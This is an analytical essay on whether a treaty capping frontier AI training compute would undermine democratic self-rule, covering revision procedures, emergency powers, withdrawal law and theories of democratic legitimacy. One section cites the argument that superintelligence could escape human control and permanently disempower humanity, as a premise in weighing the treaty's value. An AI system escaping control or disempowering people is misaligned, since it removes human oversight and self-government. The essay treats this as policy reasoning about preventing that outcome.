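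The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists of chemicals that its members must declare or destroy. If its executive council recommends a change to a list, the change passes unless a member objects within 90 days. An objection sends the change to a conference of all the members, where two thirds can approve it as a last resort. The members first used this procedure to extend the list of the most dangerous chemicals in November 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents. Attackers had used one of these agents in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The addition took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, had no veto, but it joined the consensus after the members also accepted additions that Russia had proposed.

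Other bodies rely on tacit acceptance, under which a new rule binds a state unless it objects by a deadline. The World Health Organization (WHO) changes its International Health Regulations this way. In June 2024 its members adopted amendments that created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency". Each country had ten months from the official notice to reject them. The Biden administration had helped negotiate them. On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the United States rejected the amendments. They complained of vague wording and too little public input, and said the amendments would otherwise have bound the country even though it was leaving the WHO.

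The complaint about content was overdone, since the WHO can only recommend measures such as travel restrictions. The complaint about procedure has more force. Without a letter from the US government rejecting them, new international obligations would have applied to Americans though neither house of Congress had voted on them, and whether the government sent that letter depended on who had won the last presidential election. Still, the letter did block the obligations, and no foreign government could overrule it.

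The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, also uses tacit acceptance, but an objection there protects a country less. In April 2025 its members voted 63 to 16 in favour of a measure that would make large ships pay for greenhouse gas emissions above a set level. Once the members formally adopt a measure like this, it takes effect after at least 16 months unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties that together have half of the world's merchant fleet. A country that objects is not bound by the rule, but other countries can still apply it to that country's ships in their ports.

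The United States therefore tried to prevent adoption, threatening the measure's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. On 17 October 2025 the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, until mid-October 2026. Even if they adopted the measure immediately then, it could not take effect before 2028.

A powerful country can evidently stop a rule it dislikes even when the text gives it no veto. A sovereigntist might find that reassuring for Americans, but it was worse for self-rule elsewhere, because governments that had supported the measure in April faced punishment from a foreign government if they supported it again.

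### Lowering the ceiling while a company plans a training run

Suppose that an AI treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and a company in Texas plans a run of 5 × 10^23, half the limit. The treaty's council then decides that new algorithms have made runs of that size dangerous, and proposes lowering the limit to 10^23, one fifth the size of the planned run. The treaty's revision rule determines whether anyone in the United States can stop the change.

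If every change to the limits needs new ratification, the US president can decline to submit it and 34 senators can block it, so the United States keeps as much control over later changes as it had over joining. But ratification can be slow. The Kigali Amendment, which added a group of refrigerants to the Montreal Protocol, was adopted in October 2016, and the Senate did not consent to it until September 2022.

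Under a binding majority vote like the Montreal Protocol's, no American official can stop the change alone. The US government has to find enough allies to keep the proposal below two thirds of the votes, or short of a majority in one of the two groups. If it fails and the statute adopts the limits "as adjusted", the new ceiling applies to the company without any vote in Congress. If the statute instead adopts the limits as of a fixed date, the company can go ahead, but the United States breaks its promise to the other members. The change takes at least a year, because the Protocol requires six months' notice of a proposal and another six months before an adjustment takes effect.

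Under tacit acceptance with a right to opt out, the president decides whether the United States accepts a new ceiling, because it takes effect for the country unless the president sends a letter objecting. Congress could improve on this by requiring the president to object unless both houses approve. The drawback of the opt-out is that China can use it too, and an objection from either country might lead the other to follow.

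The last possibility is that the council only recommends the lower ceiling and each legislature decides whether to enact it. In the United States, either house can refuse, 41 senators can usually prevent a vote, and the president can veto the bill, which then needs two thirds of both houses to pass. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed on a deadline for methyl bromide, and Congress wrote it into law about 13 months later. But Congress has no deadline for acting, and another time it might never act.

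The table shows how much each delay loosens the ceiling. With the same threefold yearly saving, a delay of t years loosens it by a factor of 3^t.

| Revision rule | Who in the United States can keep the new ceiling from binding the country | Likely delay | How much computing needs fall meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ratification | The president, or 34 senators | Nearly 6 years for the Kigali Amendment | More than 600 times, if the trend lasted |
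| Binding majority vote | Nobody without foreign allies | At least 1 year | 3 times |
| Tacit acceptance with opt-out | The president | 12 months at the WHO, at least 16 at the shipping agency | 3 to 4 times |
| Recommendation enacted by Congress | Either house, 41 senators, or the president unless overridden | 13 months for methyl bromide, with no upper limit | 3 times or more |

On the calendar, a binding majority vote is hardly faster than Congress at its best. Its real advantage is that it doesn't depend on every legislature acting. And all four rules are too slow for this company. With a thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second, the run takes

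5 × 10^23 ÷ 10^18 = 500,000 seconds,

or about six days. The company could finish before the diplomats had booked their flights. Only an emergency power, or a requirement to get permission for each run, could stop it in time.

Much of the need for revision is predictable, though, and governments could plan for it without delegating anything. A treaty could set the ceiling at 10^24 and reduce it to a third of its level every year. Senators could read that schedule before voting, and the ceiling would reach 10^23 after 2.1 years with no further decision. If algorithms improved more slowly than the schedule assumed, the limit would become stricter than intended, so members might want a simple way to suspend the next step. The schedule would not account for another invention as large as the transformer. To respond to one, a council might need a narrow emergency power that lapsed unless national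 legislatures confirmed it.

### The draft's own rules

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the Director-General of its technical body emergency powers. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately lower the training ceiling, change the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or change the boundaries of banned research. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it.

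So one official could stop the Texas company's run for 30 days without asking Washington first. The draft gives each government a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but it doesn't make clear whether the veto applies during those 30 days. It also doesn't forbid the Director-General from reissuing the order on day 31. Dismissing the Director-General seems to require both governments' agreement, so China could keep in office an official whom the United States wanted to remove. All of this would be easy to fix in the text.

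The rule for amending the agreement is more troubling. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on it. The other members may make recommendations, which the Council can ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. An official appointed by the US president could therefore rewrite the treaty with a Chinese counterpart without a Senate vote. The D.C. Circuit described amendments without the Senate's consent as a violation of Article II. The Senate should repeat the condition it set for the Chemical Weapons Convention, that amendments come back for its consent.

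The two-government veto also applies to loosening the limits. If Americans later elected a Congress and a president who wanted to raise the ceiling to 10^25, China could block the change. Scher and colleagues regard this as a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure. It is also what sovereigntists mean when they say that later majorities cannot undo an international rule.

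The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website oddly makes the training ceiling, the number that would affect companies most, easier to change than the preamble. Any single member can block an amendment to the main text, but the 15-member council can change the ceiling by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could lower the ceiling for the whole world.

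### Votes for governments that nobody elected

In a body where each country has one vote, undemocratic governments could have a majority. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. On the 15-member council, China and Russia would hold permanent seats, and other undemocratic governments could win some of the ten elected ones.

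McGinnis and Somin distrust international law partly because dictatorships helped shape it, and that worry applies directly here. A Chinese vote is worse than a German one because it doesn't represent any people's choice. But Americans can remove neither government, so in terms of popular self-rule alone, losing a vote to Germany is no better for them than losing one to China. Even an assembly of only democracies would give Nauru, with about 12,000 people, the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

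Negotiators have several ways to reduce the problem. They could require separate majorities of different groups of countries, as the Montreal Protocol does, with democracies as one group, though it is hard to imagine China signing that. They could weight votes by each country's share of AI chips, which would probably give the United States a veto, as it has at the International Monetary Fund. Or they could require the agreement of every country with frontier developers and accept that the limits would rarely change. Each of these protects American voters better than one vote per country, but the last two do so by giving countries without many chips less say.

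### Countries without a seat

That drawback is greatest in the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which a country such as India would have no vote even on a call for sanctions against itself. The draft does exempt countries without a seat from paying for the body's regular budget.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a common precedent for this kind of inequality, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. But an amendment to that treaty binds only the members that ratify it, so the five cannot rewrite the others' obligations the way the United States and China could under the draft.

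Kratsios argues that a people's own representatives should make its laws. Anyone who accepts that argument also has to object to an arrangement in which the United States and China make laws for Indians, even though it serves American power.

Philosophers and political scientists who defend international institutions usually propose a test other than self-rule. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that consent by states is too weak a standard, because many states do not represent their people, and that no institution could meet a demand for full global democracy. They ask instead whether democratic states continue to consent to an institution, whether it avoids serious injustice, whether it provides benefits people could not otherwise get, and whether it does what it claims to do. They also want it to be open enough for outsiders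 to check its work and challenge its goals.

The draft does poorly on several of these. The United States is the only democracy whose continuing agreement the Council needs. Other democracies consent by joining and staying, but that consent counts for less if leaving is dangerous. Outsiders would find it hard to check the body's work, because much of the evidence would come from intelligence services. The claim to provide a unique benefit is the draft's strongest point, but only for someone who already accepts that superintelligence, in the older sense, is a serious danger and that the limits would reduce it.

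A sovereigntist can accept Buchanan and Keohane's whole test and still object. The test is for whether people have good reason to support an institution and comply with its rules. An institution can pass it and still leave the people with less control over those rules than they had before.

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal come closer to the sovereigntists, although they favour global governance of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), they argue that AI governance needs at least a minimum of democracy to be legitimate, however good its outcomes. They also distinguish between kinds of authority and decision. On that approach, the people who set a training ceiling need a stronger democratic mandate than the people who count chips. The draft would meet this requirement more easily if elected legislatures set the ceiling and the technical body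 only counted chips.

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane discuss how to control bodies that nobody elects in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). By their definition, people are accountable when others can hold them to a set of standards, find out whether they have met them, and punish them if they haven't. Elections do this inside a country, but the world has no single public that could vote in them. Grant and Keohane's substitutes include supervision by member governments, control of the budget, courts, pressure from other organisations, and public reputation.

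Two of these checks are strong in the draft. The Council chooses the Director-General and sets the budget, and the two governments' separate inspections would check the technical body's work and each other's. But the draft has no independent court, so if India believed the Council had treated it unfairly, it would have to complain to the Council itself. Public scrutiny would also be limited, because the Director-General would decide when the public needed to see detailed findings.

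Grant and Keohane add that powerful states are often harder to hold to account than international organisations. In the draft, two such states control the organisation, though Americans can at least vote against the government of one of them, the United States.

### The fear of a world tyranny

The most extreme version of the objection is that a body strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere would be strong enough to rule everyone. The idea is old. Immanuel Kant, who wanted a peaceful federation of states, thought a single world state would become a "soulless despotism". The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir, has revived the fear. In a June 2025 interview with *The New York Times* and in lectures in San Francisco that autumn, he argued that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon, and that frightened people would accept a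 world government that promised peace and safety from technologies such as AI.

The argument does not depend on the theology. To stop a technology that anyone might build, an enforcer has to be able to look everywhere. An enforcer with that reach would have no rival, and if it became oppressive, nobody could stop it or move out of its territory.

The first step is stronger than it may seem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if algorithms keep improving, the size of chip cluster that governments need to monitor will also fall threefold a year. Sixteen H100 chips would become

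16 ÷ 3^3 = 0.6

of a single chip after three years, and in the end ordinary home computers would be dangerous. They say that monitoring those would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is why they want to restrict research instead. But restricting research means watching researchers. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website suggests that the agency could track the jobs and whereabouts of people who once worked on banned topics, and place its own auditors inside some organisations.

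The second step is weaker. Neither version gives the agency an army, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues it could make few lasting decisions that either of the two strongest countries opposed. It could tyrannise Americans only if the US government helped or was unable to resist. That is possible, since a president might welcome a foreign obligation as an excuse to watch American researchers. But it would be a failure of American government as much as of the treaty, and American courts could still enforce the Constitution. People in small countries have more to fear, because if Washington and Beijing agreed, those countries would have no third power to turn to.

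Scher and colleagues concede some of this. They list "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the plan's drawbacks, and say that centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers could all serve an authoritarian government. But they argue that the present course is much more dangerous, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They expect narrow powers, shared control and transparency to reduce the risk from the agreement itself.

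Even if they are right about the comparison, it doesn't justify the draft's weak restraints, because governments could add better ones without raising the ceiling. The power to make exceptions needs the most attention. The technical body can authorise training above the ceiling for purposes its head considers safe, unless one of the two governments objects. One suggested condition for ending the restrictions is a globally monitored project to develop AI. The people who enforced the ban might therefore end up controlling the world's only frontier AI. A treaty could forbid the agency to train, own or operate such models, and require a new treaty, approved by national legislatures, for any joint project.

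## Checking how a country can leave

A badly designed agency matters less if a country can leave it. The claim that later majorities cannot undo an AI limit therefore depends on whether the law lets the country leave and what it would lose by leaving.

### When international law lets a country leave

The basic rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States never ratified it, but the State Department treats much of it as customary law.

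Under Article 54, a country may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. For example, if an AI treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, the other members cannot legally keep a country in it after the three months end.

Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies when a treaty has no clause on leaving or ending it. A country then has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. A country that does have the right must still give at least 12 months' notice. Senators who find no withdrawal clause in an AI treaty should therefore assume that the country cannot leave at will.

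Article 62 lets a country leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that the most likely AI case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A court might well disagree, because negotiators already worry about this and could hardly claim not to have foreseen it. An election that brings in a new government would not qualify. Hungary argued that the fall of communism and changed economics entitled it to leave a dam treaty with Czechoslovakia, but the International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 1997.

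Cheating by another member is a better ground. Under Article 60, if one member's serious breach radically changes everyone's position, any other member may suspend the treaty for itself. A serious breach of a compute ceiling would probably have that effect. If inspectors caught China training far above the ceiling, the United States could then probably suspend its own obligation to stay below it.

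A country that gives notice of withdrawal can cancel the notice at any time before it takes effect. Once it leaves, the country has no further duties under the treaty, but Helfer points out in *Exiting Custom* (2010) that it remains responsible for earlier violations.

### Who can take the United States out

The American Constitution has a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how practice has changed since 1798, when Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. Congress and the president usually shared the decision in the 19th century. Presidents began ending treaties alone in 1899, and this became normal during the 20th century.

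Members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, but in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, without deciding whether a president can end a treaty without Congress. Four justices thought the dispute was political and courts should leave it alone. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case was premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president, but he wrote that if Congress did, the Court would have a duty to decide.

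A dispute between Congress and the president over leaving treaties began in 2020, when President Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. He ignored a statute that required him to tell Congress 120 days earlier. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in his defense that only the president can decide to leave a treaty and that Congress cannot restrict the decision. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids the president to leave NATO unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act. It appears to be the first law of its kind. Marco Rubio, now Trump's secretary of state, was one of its two main sponsors, according to The Week's *Trump probably can’t quit NATO but he can wreck it*.

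The law may soon be tested. In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO (Council on Foreign Relations, *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?*, 2026), but he did not announce a withdrawal. On 24 September two House members introduced a bill under which any step towards withdrawal would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, 2026).

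The Congressional Research Service finds no clear answer in the Supreme Court's decisions on whether a president can withdraw from a treaty when a statute forbids it. Courts are suspicious of a president who acts against a statute. But in 2015 the Supreme Court let the president disregard a statute on passports because it intruded on his exclusive power to recognise foreign governments. A court might also find that nobody had suffered the kind of injury needed to sue.

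Unless Congress passed a statute to prevent it, a president could probably withdraw from an AI treaty without Congress's approval, even if joining had required the votes of 67 senators. The treaty would therefore be legally less binding on later majorities than a statute, which can be repealed only by a vote of both houses.

But a president could leave an AI treaty that most voters and most of Congress supported. If Congress copied the NATO law, an ordinary act of Congress would be enough to leave, so the treaty would be about as easy to undo as a statute. Sovereigntists who care most about legislatures should welcome that. Such a law would not stop a president from undermining the treaty while staying in it, as The Week describes for NATO. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, a president could paralyse the Executive Council by refusing consent to everything.

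### Limits with an end date

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a compute ceiling, and studies when they should raise or abolish it. He starts with the exit terms of earlier treaties:

| Treaty | Terms for leaving | Countries that gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years' notice without reasons, to end no earlier than 1936 | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months' notice, for extraordinary events | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
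| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months' notice, for extraordinary events | United States, out in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months' notice, for extraordinary events | None |
| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | One year's notice, after the first four years | None |
| START (1991) | Six months' notice, for extraordinary events | None |
| New START (2010) | Three months' notice, for extraordinary events | None, though Russia suspended its participation |
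| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year's notice, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months' notice, for extraordinary events, but not during a war | None |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

None of these treaties sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement once its members consider the job done. Finke proposes four criteria for judging such conditions, ranked here from most to least important. The first is accuracy, meaning that members should loosen the limit only when the risk really has fallen, even if companies try to game the test. The second is preservation of sovereignty, meaning that a country that changes its mind has a plausible way out. The third is verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell whether a condition has been met. The fourth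 is precedent, meaning that a similar condition has worked before.

Finke values sovereignty mainly because a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat, whereas a sovereigntist would value it even if nobody ever cheated.

No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is familiar and easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safe. Letting countries withdraw over extraordinary events protects sovereignty best, but a withdrawal is poor evidence that the risk has fallen. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would track the risk most closely, but there is no agreed way to measure that progress.

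Finke therefore combines them. The first phase of the agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling. The members themselves would have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. Any member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

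Any five-year period includes at least one American presidential election and two House elections, so later majorities could change the government before it decided whether to continue the agreement. The agreement would be even more democratic if the Senate had to vote again before the second phase, which might have no fixed end.

Finke warns that companies could prepare for the end date by building up their capacity, and could lobby against renewal as it approached. He would also leave out a withdrawal clause if every country able to build frontier AI had joined, so a newly elected American government might have to wait up to five years to leave.

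### How much notice a country should give

Finke bases his four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free to respond before the data centre opens. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so most of those agreements require longer notice.

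The calculation assumes a ceiling roughly equal to one data centre's share of a current frontier training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, under which an outsider might not need to build anything new.

A member could also use the four months to prepare a breakout, a quick move past the limit before others can respond. Suppose it already has 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second. It could spend the notice period preparing data and software, which a simple compute ceiling does not forbid. Once free, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in

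10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15) = 1,000,000 seconds,

or less than 12 days.

A short notice period can give the other members of a treaty little protection, as North Korea showed. It gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the notice that June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of the required three months. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Many members still do not accept that it left lawfully. Longer notice would have given them more time to apply pressure, though perhaps not enough to change the outcome.

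Long notice has the opposite drawback of keeping a country in an agreement its elected government wants to leave. Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Because the agreement required a three-year wait and then a year's notice, the country remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. People who had voted for Trump in order to leave waited almost his whole term, and President Biden rejoined within months. The delay did little harm because each country sets its own target under the agreement, but four years under an unwanted AI ceiling could do much more.

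Exit terms also affect what governments will accept at the start. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the right to leave as insurance for a country that joins, and a long notice period as protection against sudden opportunism by other members. In the economic model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, governments do best to cooperate less deeply from the start when exit is possible. If the same holds for AI, China would be less willing to accept a strict ceiling from which the United States could quickly withdraw.

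Negotiators could soften the trade-off by giving the ceiling and the inspections different end dates. A country might stop being bound by the ceiling after four months but have to admit inspectors for another year. Its voters would quickly regain control of the limit, and other governments would have warning of any breakout. Treaty obligations can continue after a country withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves.

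### What leaving the draft agreement would cost

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would have no end date. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. That decision would be the member's alone, so a new American president would not need China's permission to leave.

Leaving would be difficult because, during those 12 months, the country would have to hand over or permanently disable every chip cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100 chips, along with its advanced chipmaking machines. For the United States, that would mean closing almost all its AI data centres, including those that only run existing models. Even after leaving, the country would face Protective Actions, such as the bombing of a data centre, if it tried to build superintelligence in the older sense.

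Scher and colleagues admit that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They want barriers to withdrawal because one country's exit could restart the race. They also mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the American and Chinese governments permanently shut down each other's chips.

A legal right to leave does not make leaving practical, though people often assume it does. The draft lets the United States withdraw on a year's notice. But withdrawal would not help a later majority that wanted to train larger models, because the country would have no large clusters to train them on. The claim that later majorities cannot undo the limit is therefore largely right in practice, even though the draft legally allows them to withdraw. The claim is much weaker against Finke's proposal, under which the United States would still have its chips and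 factories when it left.

### Whether AI could bind later majorities more firmly

Advocates of a strict agreement can reply that AI itself might end self-rule. Scher and colleagues argue that AI systems could become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. Voters can elect a government that will leave a treaty, even if the consequences are severe, but they could not vote a hostile superintelligence out of power. On this view, a ceiling protects self-rule because it leaves future voters able to decide.

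The argument assumes that superintelligence could escape human control, that people could never regain control, that the agreement would make this less likely, and that people could still undo the agreement. Let p be the chance that AI permanently ends self-rule without the agreement, and q the chance that it does so despite the agreement. Let r be the chance that self-rule survives AI but people can never undo the agreement. Later majorities are more likely to keep their choice under the agreement only if

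p > q + r.

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. If p is 10 per cent and the agreement halves the danger, r has to be below 5 per cent. Someone who thinks p is close to zero has no reason to accept the argument.

This makes the draft's withdrawal clause awkward for its defenders. Making it harder to leave may reduce q by preventing a new race, but it also raises r. Easy withdrawal keeps r low, but the agreement may then fail to prevent the disaster it was meant to prevent.

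Opponents of limits can reply that the benefits people give up may also be unrecoverable. If a ceiling delays a cancer treatment by five years, no later majority can bring back the patients who die in the meantime. Finke accepts that limits would mean forgoing benefits, as do Scher and colleagues. The draft's exemptions for existing models and specialised research would reduce the loss.

The reply gives a serious reason to consider the harm from delay, but most of that harm is to people's welfare rather than their power to decide. After a five-year delay, voters could still choose a government that raised the ceiling. Countries could also lose self-rule, though, if one that cheated or stayed outside the agreement used the delay to gain lasting power over the rest. By the estimate Finke uses, American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a secret project might not need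 long to take the lead.

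## Comparing the agreement with self-rule without one

People who make the sovereignty objection focus on the control voters lose when their country joins an agreement. Whether that loss is worth accepting also depends on what those voters control if the country stays out. American voters elect a Congress that can regulate every AI developer in the United States, but they have no vote on what a company in Hangzhou trains, even though a dangerous enough system built there could harm them as much as one built in California.

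### Dahl's dilemma

The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl described the general problem in "A Democratic Dilemma" (Political Science Quarterly, 1994). In a small political unit, each citizen has a good deal of influence, but the unit can do little about many of the things that matter most to her. A larger unit can deal with more of those things, but she has less influence over it. Many Europeans had opposed the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which created the European Union. According to Dayican, Denters and van der Kolk, this opposition led Dahl to ask how democracy could stay vital in so large a community.

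Simple arithmetic shows how fast a citizen's influence falls. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, imagined a meeting at which everyone may speak for ten minutes. A committee of ten finishes in an hour and forty minutes, but an assembly of 10,000 citizens needs more than 200 eight-hour days. Electing representatives solves that problem, but leaves most citizens with almost no contact with the people who decide. Each member of the US House of Representatives has about 760,000 constituents. To give every one of them ten minutes, a member would need

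760,000 × 10 ÷ (8 × 60) = about 15,800 eight-hour days,

or 43 years without a day off.

A person loses most of her influence over a decision when it moves from her town to the national government, before any international body is involved. An American who writes to her representative about AI therefore has very little personal influence left to lose. But she and other Americans can together remove the people who decide, and sovereigntists worry about losing that collective power.

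People can value this power without using it much. Dahl (1999), in *The Past and Future of Democracy*, distinguished having political rights from exercising them. Few Europeans discussed politics often, but West Germans and the Dutch, when surveyed about what a democracy needs, overwhelmingly named political rights and opportunities. So voters could still lose something if an agency set training limits, even though hardly any of them would take part in a debate about those limits.

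Dahl's dilemma fits AI fairly well. A few dozen angry residents might persuade a city council to refuse permission for a data centre, but the company can build somewhere else. Congress can stop a training run anywhere in the United States. Only an agreement that includes China could limit training in both countries, but an American voter would have less influence over that agreement than over Congress.

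A bigger unit is not always more effective, though. In *Size and Democracy Revisited*, Røiseland and Vabo (2019) question the supposed trade-off between participation and problem-solving in local government. An AI treaty with a hundred members but without China would cover far more countries than an agreement between the United States and China, but would probably reduce the danger less. The treaty's members would give up some self-rule and get little in return.

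One of Dahl's remedies was to give people more control over smaller matters that affect their daily lives, so that they would not feel increasingly powerless as other decisions moved farther away. An AI treaty could follow this advice by covering only the largest training runs. Towns could still decide whether to accept data centres, and school boards whether to allow AI in classrooms. This would not restore anyone's say over the limit on training runs, but it would avoid taking other decisions away from people unnecessarily.

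Dahl did not believe international bodies could become democratic as countries had. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he argued that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". In the Siena lecture he listed the institutions that a democratic country needs, beginning with elected officials who control policy and with frequent, fair elections. He expected bureaucrats and politicians to keep running international organisations by bargaining among themselves, within very wide limits set by treaties. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, an economist's response in the same book, finds his pessimism convincing.

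The Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would match Dahl's description closely, since American and Chinese officials would make its decisions by bargaining. If Dahl is right, defenders of such a body should explain what voters would get in return for the control they lose, rather than call the body democratic.

### Whether an international body can strengthen democracy

Many defenders of international bodies accept that these bodies cause some loss of democracy but argue that the results justify it. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik go further in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), arguing that belonging to an international body can improve a country's own democracy, even one that already works well.

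Keohane and colleagues think that a people governs itself when it can carry out its considered choices over the long run, and that critics such as Dahl, Rubenfeld and Rabkin put too much weight on direct participation. Self-government in this sense requires elections, but also restraints on special interests, protection for minorities and informed debate. Democracies already give part of this work to unelected courts and central banks, and Keohane and colleagues think international bodies can do some of it too.

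Their main example of restraining special interests is trade. A tariff on steel is worth a great deal to a few steelmakers and costs each car buyer a little, so only the steelmakers organise. Members of Congress traded votes for one another's tariffs until American tariffs reached a record high in 1930. In 1934 Congress passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which let the president cut tariffs in exchange for cuts abroad. American exporters then had a reason to fight tariffs at home, because foreign markets would open only if the American market did. On this account, later world trade bodies strengthened this effect.

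The best evidence on minorities comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which had issued more than 8,000 judgments by the time Keohane and colleagues wrote. The people who brought the cases had won about 80 per cent of them. One line of cases concerned discrimination against gay people in the British armed forces. On debate, Keohane and colleagues point to the international scientific assessments that helped persuade governments to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals, and to the UN's climate panel. They also suggest that Americans could have learned something in 2003 from the refusal of several democracies on the Security Council to support the invasion of Iraq.

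Keohane and colleagues don't claim that this always happens. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council required governments to freeze the assets of people whom a UN committee had listed in closed proceedings, without the usual legal safeguards. About 450 people and institutions in Europe had their assets frozen. Keohane and colleagues count this as damage to democracy. They also say good results are not enough to prove their case. If an expert body repeatedly overruled an informed majority that respected other people's rights, it might govern well but would not be democratic.

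In *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Gartzke and Naoi (2011) think the argument confuses democracy with good government. A country can have honest officials and sensible trade policy without being a democracy. They argue that a country is democratic because its government has to respond to the popular will. An international body that improves a country's policies while weakening this responsiveness makes the country better governed but less democratic.

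Gartzke and Naoi also doubt that international bodies escape special interests. Companies that have won over national politicians will try to do the same abroad, where no election can punish the officials who help them. They cite research showing that campaign contributions from financial institutions influenced how members of Congress voted on a bailout through the International Monetary Fund, and that private lenders influenced the conditions attached to the Fund's loans. Other researchers have examined how governments use foreign aid to buy votes at the United Nations and the International Whaling Commission. The 1934 trade law, an act of Congress meant to help exporters, led to agreements with one country at a time and needed no international organisation.

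In their reply, *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics* (2011), Keohane and colleagues complain that Gartzke and Naoi misquoted them. They had written that *participation* was only one democratic value among several, and their critics changed the word to *representation*. The difference matters because a government can become more representative when fewer people take part directly, for instance if an organised minority had been dominating the meetings. They add that exporters who want free trade are not a harmful faction if the whole community benefits from it. But they agree that international bodies may yield to special interests, and call this their critics' most important point. They leave to further research the question of when such bodies are more exposed to that pressure than an established democracy acting alone.

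The reply is right about the misquotation, but it doesn't address the sovereigntist's main worry. Keohane and colleagues themselves say that accountability is crucial to modern democracy, and an American voter may reasonably ask how she could hold an AI agency to account. They answer in their 2009 article, much as Hathaway does, that international bodies depend on governments, which can refuse to comply or leave. But a country would have to give up its large chip clusters before leaving the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues.

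### What this means for an AI agency

No international body has yet limited AI training, so the evidence on both sides of this debate comes from trade, lending, human rights and the environment. It shows what to look for in an AI agency, but it doesn't show what would happen under one.

Keohane and colleagues expect special interests to win when their gains are concentrated, certain and immediate, while the majority's interests are spread out, uncertain or far in the future. Frontier AI seems to fit this pattern, because a few companies and their investors stand to gain a great deal soon, while a catastrophe, if one came, would hurt everybody later. But this fit is not evidence that companies have captured American AI policy. To show that, a researcher would have to find a limit that informed voters wanted and company lobbying prevented.

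An agency could also create new special interests. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so a company that already owned one trained with 10^26 FLOP would have a product that no competitor could legally match. It would have a strong commercial reason to keep the ceiling low, even if the danger had passed. Other companies would lobby the technical body for exemptions. Gartzke and Naoi predict that this kind of problem arises when an international body gains the power to create winners and losers.

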